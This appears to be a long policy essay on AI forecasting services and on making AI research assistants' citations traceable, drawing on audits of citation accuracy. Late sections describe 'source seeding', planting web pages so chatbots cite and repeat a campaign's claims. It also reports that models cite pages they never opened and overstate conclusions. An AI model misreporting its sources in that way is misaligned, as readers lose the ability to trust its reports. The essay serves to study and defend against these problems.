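A date on the operator's own website proves little, because the operator can edit the page. Sending every forecast to an outside archive on release solves this. If a forecast must stay private for a while, the operator can publish a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. Anyone who later gets the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. But an operator could file two forecasts of the port strike, one at 90% and one at 10%, and reveal only the more accurate one. The service should therefore number every forecast and reveal them all by a fixed date, so that readers can tell from a gap in the numbers if one was withheld.

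Scoring only the last forecast before an event makes a service look better than it is if it waits until the outcome is nearly certain to move off 50%. Suppose a service gives a strike a 50% chance for 29 days and a 95% chance on the thirtieth, when the strike has all but started. If the strike happens, the last forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. The average over the thirty days is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The average is closer to how useful the forecasts were to a hospital preparing for the strike.

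Easy questions can also improve a service's score without any improvement in its forecasts. A service with an average Brier score of 0.20 on ten hard questions can improve that average to 0.02 by adding 90 events that it rates at 2% and that never happen. The remedy is to compare its score with that of a simple baseline on the same questions, such as the market price or how often such events have happened before. If the service's average improves while its lead over the baseline shrinks, the questions are getting easier.

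### What to withhold

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) gives a reason to hesitate before publishing anything. In its model, each person has a private clue about the state of the world, and everyone sees a public one. People want to act on the truth but also to match each other, as a depositor cares both whether a bank is sound and whether others are withdrawing. The public clue is a better guide to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

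Write r for the weight people put on matching others, and α and β for the precision of the public and private clues (one divided by the variance of the error). The average squared error in people's actions is then

E = [α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the error is 1 without a public clue. A weak public clue (α = 1/8) raises the error to 1.33. The error returns to 1 at α = 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at α = 1.

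Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to argue for openness. Making the public clue more precise can do harm only if that clue is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones, which Svensson thought extremely unlikely for a central bank. In a reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this but gave an example in which a central bank's best estimate can leave people worse off than a cruder one, because the best estimate shares an error with people's private information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found a stronger case against disclosure when the publisher also acts on the economy, as a central bank does.

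An AI service that forecasts about as well as the best humans should usually clear Svensson's threshold. Shared errors are more worrying, since the service, a hospital and its suppliers may all consult similar models that draw on the same news. Including the market price makes a forecast more accurate but less independent of the market, so a service that does this should publish the forecast both with and without the price.

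Another worry about election forecasts is that people who think the result is settled won't vote. Westwood and colleagues ran two experiments on this. In the first, 4,151 Americans read a projection for a candidate in an imaginary Senate race, where 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. Those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

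The second experiment was a game with 1,171 players. In each of five rounds, players joined one of two teams, saw its projected vote share and chance of winning, and could pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

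*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) collected the objections. Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, said the participants were underconfident. Gelman saw no evidence of that, but in the first experiment, people who saw an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70% on average. They still expected a lopsided vote, which could be enough to keep someone at home. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. The other team replied that 93% of its own participants had said they would vote, which left little room for an effect to show until voting cost something.

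Gelman concluded that probabilities mislead people about margins, but didn't know whether this could swing an election. That doubt seems right, since a $1 game lacks the campaigners and sense of civic duty that influence real voters. The evidence is too weak to justify withholding election forecasts, but it is a good reason to print the vote share next to the chance of winning. This will help only partly, because people who saw both numbers still overestimated the margin.

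Some forecasts change the event they describe. Suppose a shortage has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and every 10 points in the published forecast prompt enough early shipping to cut that chance by 5 points. Publishing 80% would then lower the true chance to 40%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 53%, the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.5p. With a bank run, there may be two such forecasts. If publishing 5% keeps depositors calm and publishing 90% prompts them all to withdraw, either forecast would be accurate once published, and the operator would in effect be choosing how likely the run is.

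Forethought expects this to become serious only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves time to prepare. FiveThirtyEight's error moved prices with far less trust than that, although it didn't change the election. A service can publish both the 80% and the 53% for the shortage and explain the difference. For the bank run, it should probably publish only a figure for the whole banking sector.

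The same approach suits forecasts that would help an attacker. Ranking ten water utilities by their risk of a successful cyberattack would help them but also give attackers a list of targets. The service can publish the average risk and tell each utility its own risk in confidence. Regulation FD has a comparable exception for people who owe the company a duty of confidence. The utilities would hold private information, so they need the same trading ban as staff. The service should also publish how many forecasts it withholds and why. If that number keeps growing, or many of the withheld forecasts concern its funders, that suggests the exception is being abused.

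### Who pays, and what they get for it

A government can fund public forecasts but can also cut the budget after an embarrassing one, and donors can lose interest. Subscriptions are steadier, and subscribers don't have to get the forecasts early. Before 2007, about 150 subscribers each paid the University of Michigan thousands of dollars a year and all heard the sentiment index at the same time on a conference call. News media usually got the figures from them soon afterwards. A forecasting service could similarly charge for alerts, data feeds and help using the forecasts.

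Under the most common arrangement, a service publishes forecasts on general questions to build its reputation and earns its revenue by selling answers to clients' own questions. This leaves a large gap between what the public and clients learn. For example, anyone can read that a port strike has a 70% chance, but only the client learns which of seven suppliers would miss its deliveries, and that answer may be worth far more.

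Each way to narrow the gap has drawbacks. If the service banned private questions, it would lose the income from them, and a hospital could no longer ask privately about its own port. Publishing private answers after 30 days would let outsiders score them, but most of their trading value would be gone by then, and publication could expose a reporter's unfinished investigation. A rule modelled on Regulation FD would allow private answers for clients who use them in their own operations, but would require the service to publish answers for clients likely to trade on them at the same time as it delivers them. This seems the best compromise, although a large company may do both. The service should also report how much computation it spends on public and on private questions. A falling public share, or public questions that grow vaguer each year, would suggest that the free forecasts have become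 advertising for the paid ones.

### A model policy, and how to get around it

A short policy could read:

1. Anyone may propose a question. The service lists the proposals it rejects, with reasons.
2. It releases forecasts every Monday at noon, to everyone at once, and releases urgent changes the same way.
3. Nobody outside the forecasting team sees a forecast before release, except under clause 6. If one leaks, the service publishes it within an hour.
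4. Staff, contractors and funders don't trade on an event while they know of an unpublished forecast about it.
5. The service numbers and archives every forecast, and scores each day's forecast against a baseline.
6. It withholds a forecast only to prevent serious harm, may warn those at risk in confidence, and publishes a monthly count.
7. Clients may ask private questions, but nobody gets an early answer to a published question.
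8. The service publishes its income by source.

Suppose an operator adopts all eight clauses but still wants to earn money from a hedge fund. The public list includes the question of whether strikes will disrupt American ports this year. On Thursday the fund asks whether dockworkers at one port will walk out before the 14th. Because this is a different question, the fund gets its answer immediately, while the public forecast doesn't change until Monday. No staff member trades, but a sister company that licenses the same system runs the same question and buys contracts. The fund's analysts also get a weekly call about "methodology", in which they learn which news the system is weighting heavily. The operator uses past strike rates as the benchmark for its forecasts even though a market price exists, and it reports the fund's fees as "research services".

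Tighter wording would stop much of this. Clause 7 could require the service to update a published forecast before giving any private answer that would move it by five points or more. Clause 4 could include affiliates and anyone else with access to the same system. Outside auditors would need to see the question logs to check either rule. The fund could still ask about a supplier that no public question covers, and only a ban on private questions would prevent that.

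## Requiring outputs that can be traced to their sources

Builders can make a research assistant's output *source-traceable*, meaning that each claim points to the source it is based on, so readers can check it. This helps because an answer to a new question hasn't been scored yet, and readers have to judge it by its evidence. By contrast, a hospital can judge a forecasting service by its past scores, even if nobody explains the forecasts.

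Like the release of OpenScholar's code, traceability should help a patients' group more than a wealthy lobbying firm, though it doesn't stop anyone from using the tool. Traceability also makes it harder for a builder to slant answers unnoticed. How much it helps depends on what the builder has to provide, because a link alone guarantees very little.

### Five levels of traceability

Suppose an AI research assistant writes that dockworkers rejected a pay offer by 71% to 29%, and cites a news article. A funder could set any of five requirements, listed from weakest to strongest.

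| Requirement | How to test it | An error that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A working link | Software requests the page | The article is about football |
| A page on the topic | A person or an AI judge compares the subjects | The article covers the dispute but gives no vote count |
| A quoted passage | Software searches the page for the exact words | The quotation is real but describes last year's vote |
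| A passage that supports the exact claim | A person or an AI judge compares the claim with the passage in context | The article repeats a wrong figure from a press release |
| A chain back to the original data | Someone follows each citation to the union's own count | The union miscounted |

The fourth level is *citation support*, which means that the cited source contains what the claim attributes to it. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give an example that reaches the second level but not the fourth. A claim that a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a finite sum of terms cites a textbook page about Taylor series, but the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

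A working link may not let every reader or program check the source. When Al Kalbani and colleagues tested AI literature searches for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked all of Claude Code's automated requests, although its articles are free to read after a year. The publisher Wiley offers older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so software can't search them for a phrase. Quoting the passage next to the claim partly solves this, because a reader without a subscription can at least read the quote.

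### How tools attach sources

Most research assistants search first, then write the answer and add citations as they go, but they may have read very little of what they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search snippets, typically 585 characters long, so it would probably miss a qualification that appears deep in a study.

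Other tools write first and then search for a source for each sentence. This can supply missing citations, but the search may find a page that only sounds similar, and the page it finds played no part in producing the claim. Citations to specific passages are easier to check. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document, so readers can easily confirm that a quotation is genuine. The model can still pick a genuine sentence that doesn't support the claim.

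Many AI research assistants also pass material between several agents, which introduces errors. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source systems agent by agent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets taken from a single page had a 3.8% error rate, while summaries of everything a search had returned had a 62% error rate. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims with no basis in its material, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling this agent to avoid uncited material and giving it source snippets instead of other agents' notes together raised the share of fully supported claims by 5%.

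### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, eight of them with one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

A builder can raise either citation precision or citation recall in ways that lower the other. A tool that makes ten claims and cites a source only for the safest one can score 100% on precision but only 10% on recall. A tool that attaches all its sources to every claim may get high recall, but its precision will be poor, and a reader might have to open a dozen pages to find the one that supports the claim. A funder should therefore set a minimum score for both.

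Studies define these measures differently, so their numbers aren't always comparable. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "citation accuracy" to mean precision, but its "thoroughness" differs from recall as defined above because it compares the correct citations in an answer with all the correct citations the answer could have included. If two pages support a claim and the answer cites only one, the answer scores lower, although most readers would be satisfied with one.

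### Invented links are the easier problem

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten models and research agents, all now old. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work. The team counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0% of its links and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13.3%. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of the links counted as invented may have once worked.

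Results also varied by subject. In a second test, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Software can fix most dead links. In one test, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a short program to check their links and correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed. Builders therefore have to check the final answer even when the model has a link checker.

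### Real pages that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software extracted each cited claim, fetched the cited page and asked an AI judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of claims.

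| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 despite its perfect links.

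As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. The team suspects that the models mix up facts when combining more sources. A funder should therefore test a tool at the search depth its users will get, and shouldn't take a long source list as a sign of quality.

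Some of the failures may come from the method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have counted unrelated background remarks as failures.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research tools in August 2025. They summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, although it was only 31.4% for GPT-5's ordinary web search. GPT-5's deep research mode reached 79.1%. The figures for individual tools should be treated with some caution because the paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

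The same audit included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided if it left out either the arguments for or the arguments against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers 54.7% of the time, and Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode 94.8%. An answer can be one-sided even if every citation in it is correct, so balance needs to be tested separately from citation accuracy.

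### Audits of newer models

More recent audits find fewer invented links but many other problems. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests on models including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. Only 1–2% of the cited links were invented, but the citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time.

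Another citation in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. Between 14% and 53% of all claims rested on pages that the tool had found but never cited, so readers couldn't check them even if they were true. At least 15–20% matched nothing the tool had found. In ChatGPT's answers, these unmatched claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation.

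Singha Roy and colleagues looked at the conclusions that research reports draw from many sources. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and counterevidence. An AI judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On one set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions with a rating of 3 or more, which the study treats as a material overstatement, was:

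| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

One report, for example, concluded that three ways of making a model more efficient would together keep even a very large model fast. Its sources showed that each could help in some settings, but none included a test of all three together. A checker who compared each part of the conclusion with its citation could have approved it.

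When the team gave the models the full text of the documents they cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence, overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced them much less.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems, including OpenAI's newer Astra, could tell if anyone had already studied a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper came close to answering the question. With so few claims, the true error rate could be anywhere from 38% to 100%, but failed searches can't explain the errors because the models were given the papers.

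### AI judges make mistakes too

Most of these figures depend on AI judges, which disagree with each other. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges on the same answers and got unsupported-citation rates from about 3% to 18%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar gap for Reddit's AI search tool. One judge flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

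Strict AI judges tend to reject good citations. Leung and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Cited but Not Verified*, compared eight AI judges with human-reviewed labels on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The judges caught most of the deliberate errors, but they wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the source supported. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but none was clearly better than the others on this task.

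This can change a result a lot. Suppose a judge rejects 30% of good citations and accepts 5% of bad ones. A tool with a true support rate of 80% would then score 57%:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57%.

The 39–77% range may therefore be too low, but it's hard to say by how much. Leung and colleagues tested the judges on a document full of deliberate errors, in which sources supported only 18.4% of the claims, and judges may behave differently on ordinary answers.

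Letting a tool check its own work helps somewhat. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks caught 21 of the 26 wrong claims but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

Goo and colleagues describe a way to limit how many bad citations an imperfect judge misses. Suppose people label citations until they have found 99 that don't support their claims, and the judge gives each of these a score from 0 (no support) to 1. To catch at least 90% of bad citations, the builder sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. The tool then flags every new citation that scores at or below that value. The 90% guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the labelled ones, and the tool may also flag many good citations.

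### Tracing claims to the original data

A claim can be fully supported by its citations and still be wrong. Ten news articles may all repeat one press release, or a page that someone published to influence AI answers. Forethought proposes addressing this with *provenance tracing*, in which software would break documents into single claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and rate the reliability of every step. It would also look for circular citations and conflicts of interest. Public databases would store the results.

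Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to tracing claims back through a chain of sources, but expects errors to build up along the way. If software gets each step right 95% of the time, for example, it gets a five-step chain right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Cost is another problem. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would flag misleading rhetoric and misrepresented citations, would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars to check an hour's reading. Tracing every claim back several steps could cost more, so it makes most sense for documents with many readers. Forethought also suggests a much smaller product, a button that checks whether a paper says what someone claims and shows the two texts side by side.

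Goldhaber and Sourbut describe similar infrastructure, a "full epistemic stack", in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. One layer would record observations and who made them. Another would link claims to their evidence and to counterarguments. Judgements about whom to trust would come last, in whatever application the reader uses, so people who disagree about trust could still share the same records. A common format would let everyone reuse an investigation that one person had done.

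They leave several problems open. The system would be a public good that someone has to fund, and they think philanthropy will have to cover part of the cost. They say the biggest challenge is plausibly getting people to use it at all. Open contributions would also let people in bad faith add false sources or leave out real ones. They suggest that several bodies, similar to public libraries, could maintain the records while others endorse or criticise them. That seems safer than letting anyone edit, but it would give people a reason to try to gain control of those bodies.

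A complete chain of sources may still not show who paid for one of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by a paid affiliate. Their audit checks whether the source has a tie to the subject, whether the answer adopts the source's claim, whether the tie matters, and whether the answer discloses it. If any of these is unknown, the audit marks the case as unresolved rather than clean. They have tested the software only on artificial records, so it isn't yet clear how reliably anyone can make these checks on real pages.

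### A requirement for a grant

A funder can reasonably demand citation support for every factual claim today, and a chain to the original data for the few numbers that matter most. A grant could say:

1. The tool links every factual claim to a source and shows the supporting passage beside it.
2. For any number that a conclusion depends on, the tool links to the original data or states that it couldn't find them.
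3. The builder freezes a version for testing. The funder then chooses 100 questions from real users' requests, across several subjects, including 30 on disputed issues, and runs them at the normal settings.
4. Reviewers draw four factual claims at random from each answer, 400 in all, and also take each answer's main conclusion. Two people check each item independently, and a third settles disagreements.
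5. At least 360 of the 400 claims have full support from their own citations, and at least 90% of the citations on those claims are correct. A claim without a citation fails, as does one whose source the reviewers can't read.
6. At least 80 of the 100 conclusions stay within the evidence in the cited sources, and at least 24 of the 30 answers on disputed issues give the main arguments on both sides.
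7. Software checks every link, and fewer than 1% of references are invented.
8. The funder publishes the questions, answers and verdicts.

Clause 7 needs a definition of "invented". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) has a sensible one, which counts a real work cited with the wrong year as real but a real title listed with another work's authors as fabricated. The paper's automatic reference checker agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, so a person should check whatever the software flags.

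A sample of 400 claims is large enough to separate good tools from mediocre ones. If claims pass or fail independently, a tool with a true support rate of 85% has less than a 1% chance of reaching the 360 supported claims needed to pass, and a tool at 93% has about a 99% chance. But claims in the same answer tend to fail together. If this makes the 400 claims equivalent to only 250 independent ones, the chances become about 1.5% and 97%. A tool at exactly 90% passes about half the time, so builders should aim higher than 90%.

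None of the 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* reached 90%, though AI judges may have marked some of them too harshly. But a builder can check each claim before the user sees it and delete any that fail. The 80% mark for conclusions also looks achievable, since Luna reached 88% with full documents and better instructions.

People should do the final test because AI judges disagree so much. If each check takes ten minutes, two people checking 500 items need about 167 hours. At the $25 an hour that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues paid, that comes to about $4,200, plus the cost of settling disagreements. Once people have measured an AI judge's errors, it can monitor the tool between tests. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) shows one way to measure them: three people labelled 200 samples for each kind of judgement the AI had to make.

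The easiest way to pass the test without improving the tool is to have it make fewer claims. A tool that reports only that a strike vote took place will have excellent citation support but be useless to a hospital. To prevent this, the funder can ask experts to list in advance the points a good answer should cover, and require the tool to cover at least as many as a leading general-purpose assistant. A builder could also switch to a cheaper model after passing. The grant should therefore require a new test whenever the model changes, and the funder should hold back part of the money until the final test.

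## Whether source links protect readers

Citation support means that a reader who opens a link will find a page that backs the answer's claim. This protects readers only if they, or someone acting for them, open the links, and if the linked pages are not deceptive.

### Links raise trust even when nobody opens them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed in ten of their own questions, read GPT-4's answers, which were cut to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five numbered citations. Some participants got citations to pages a Google search had found for the answer, while others got citations to pages found for somebody else's question.

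Citations raised people's trust in answers, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and more than half of participants never checked any. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even those who checked may not have read the page. They gave lower ratings, but doubt may have led them to check.

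In a larger experiment, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology, who may also be less likely to spot a bad source. The result may differ from Ding's because a random address often looks wrong at a glance, while an invented one can look right.

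Someone trying to mislead readers benefits from links that nobody opens, because most readers will believe a false claim a little more if the chatbot repeating it adds a citation.

### How often people open links

Studies of real browsing find even less checking than Ding's experiment did. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) covers desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. In a smaller test, reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

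| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, less for the other eight |
| Shi and colleagues | Visiting any outside website from ChatGPT | 5.4% of sessions |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |

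The ChatGPT figure is hard to interpret. It includes conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web, which makes link-opening look rarer than it is. But it also counts visits made for other reasons, such as shopping, and a session can contain many answers. The rate was higher when people were also browsing developer sites (13.6%) or academic sites (12.9%), so people doing technical work may check more often.

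People say they click on source links much more often than these records show. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey said they always or often click through to the original news source. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they click through to links. Some of the gap may arise because people check news more than other answers, but people also tend to overstate habits they think they should have.

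AI summaries also reduce visits to other websites. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people and used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked 38 ordinary results per 100 searches, compared with 61 for people who couldn't. Citations inside the overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can verify its AI answers by checking the sources. People can do this, but few do. An OpenAI engineer said users "won't click" links, according to a court brief quoted in Southern's *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (2026).

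### A report with 40 claims

Suppose an AI research assistant writes a report with 40 cited claims, but the cited sources support only 20 of them. A reader who checks four claims will, on average, find two of the unsupported ones and miss the other 18.

If 20 of a report's 40 claims are bad, a reader who checks four at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and may then stop trusting the rest. Light checking is therefore fairly good at exposing a careless tool, but much worse at exposing one designed to deceive carefully. If only one of the 40 claims is false, the same reader has a 10% chance of finding it. At the 1% click rate for AI Overviews, the chance is about 1%.

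The two starting figures come from different settings. "Half unsupported" is typical of recent audits of long, heavily cited answers, while the "one in ten" checking rate comes from paid participants reading three-sentence answers to questions they had made up for an experiment. Ding and colleagues also counted answers, not individual claims. A journalist about to publish would presumably check much more than one claim in ten. No study has measured both rates for the same readers and reports.

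The estimate shows that adding links leaves most of the errors in place, but it doesn't measure how many people end up with false beliefs. An unsupported claim may still be true, and readers don't choose which claims to check at random. Someone who checks only the claim that a decision depends on may be well protected by opening one link.

### Planting pages for AI systems to cite

A deceiver can also supply the source that an AI tool links to. *Source seeding* means publishing web pages to change what AI systems retrieve, cite and say. A Reuters story from October 2026, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, describes a plan that the Texas firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, posting on Reddit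 and YouTube, and buying placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign didn't answer Reuters's questions, so it isn't clear whether it adopted the plan. Visigent says its clients include six political campaigns.

The plan depends partly on being able to trace a chatbot's answers to their sources. A consultant can ask a chatbot the questions voters ask, note which sites it cites, and buy space on them. The same links can help a reporter find the planted page, but the reporter may not have a budget for this work, as the consultant does.

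Some seeding helps voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots had no information about the race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots also get voting facts wrong. A rule against all writing aimed at AI systems would therefore remove useful corrections. A better rule would target hidden sponsorship and false claims.

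States can do this on a larger scale. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and seem to attract few human readers. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat its claims and whether influencing chatbots is its main purpose. The risk is probably greatest on subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. If no newspaper has denied a rumour about a small town's mayor, a search may find only a few planted pages.

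For *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit from May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. This suggests that these search tools don't reliably screen out mass-produced text, which makes it easy to plant pages for them to cite. Not all of the flagged sources were necessarily planted or wrong, since a clinic may use AI to write accurate advice and detection software makes mistakes. Allaham and Diakopoulos also point to evidence that reputable news sites block AI systems' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, so the pages these systems can reach may be worse than the web as a whole.

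### Why a planted page passes the tests

Suppose a consultant publishes a page falsely stating that a senator missed 40 votes on port safety, and an AI assistant repeats the claim and cites the page. The link works, the page is on topic, and the quoted words appear there and fully support the claim. Tracing the claim back to the original data might expose the lie, because the official voting record is public. But if the claim were about a private survey, the consultant could post an invented table of results, and tracing it would lead only to that table.

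Stricter tests of whether a source supports a claim could favour planted pages. Their writers can put each claim in a short sentence that answers a likely question, which software can easily match. A careful news article may give a figure in one paragraph and an important qualification six paragraphs later, so an automatic checker is more likely to reject an accurate summary of it. A tool that deletes every claim that fails the test could then remove claims drawn from the article and keep the planted ones.

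### Accurate citations in a misleading answer

An answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that Google's AI answered a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" by listing better mood and concentration, less appetite and less muscle tension. The query asked only for benefits, but someone deciding whether to start vaping also needs to know about addiction.

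This kind of selection is harder to spot with research. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested whether automation reduces injuries in ports, and only three found that it does. A report that cites only those three, and describes each correctly, scores 100% for citation precision and recall. A reader who opens every link will find nothing wrong, because the report doesn't link to the other seven studies.

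Citation lists help little here because tools cite only a small part of what they find. In the chat histories that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned and Claude cited 19.9%. Most of the rest were probably irrelevant or repetitive, but a reader can't tell whether a tool left out a duplicate or the strongest counterargument. Search may also make answers sound more certain. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that answers from search-based systems contain less hedging than answers from a GPT model without search.

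### Remedies that don't depend on clicking

Automatic checking before display works best against unsupported claims. In the 40-claim report, suppose a checker catches 80% of the 20 unsupported claims but also wrongly rejects 30% of the 20 supported ones, an error rate within the range that Leung and colleagues found for AI judges. The reader then sees 18 claims, 4 of them unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 50% to 22% without anyone opening a link. The checker also removes six supported claims, though a tool could show rejected claims in a separate list instead of deleting them. Neither measure protects against a planted page or a one-sided selection.

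Source-quality labels are meant to counter planted pages. Ouyang and Narechania suggest credibility warnings and displays of where information came from. Their students hovered over references more often than they clicked them, so a label needs to be visible in the answer itself. Visigent's plan to buy placements on respected sites would easily get around labels for whole websites. Such labels would also penalise a new local news site that nobody has rated yet. A label for the individual page, such as "paid placement" or "published by the candidate", is more informative and requires less judgement about whom to trust. But someone who plants a page and hides the payment will avoid the label unless someone else investigates.

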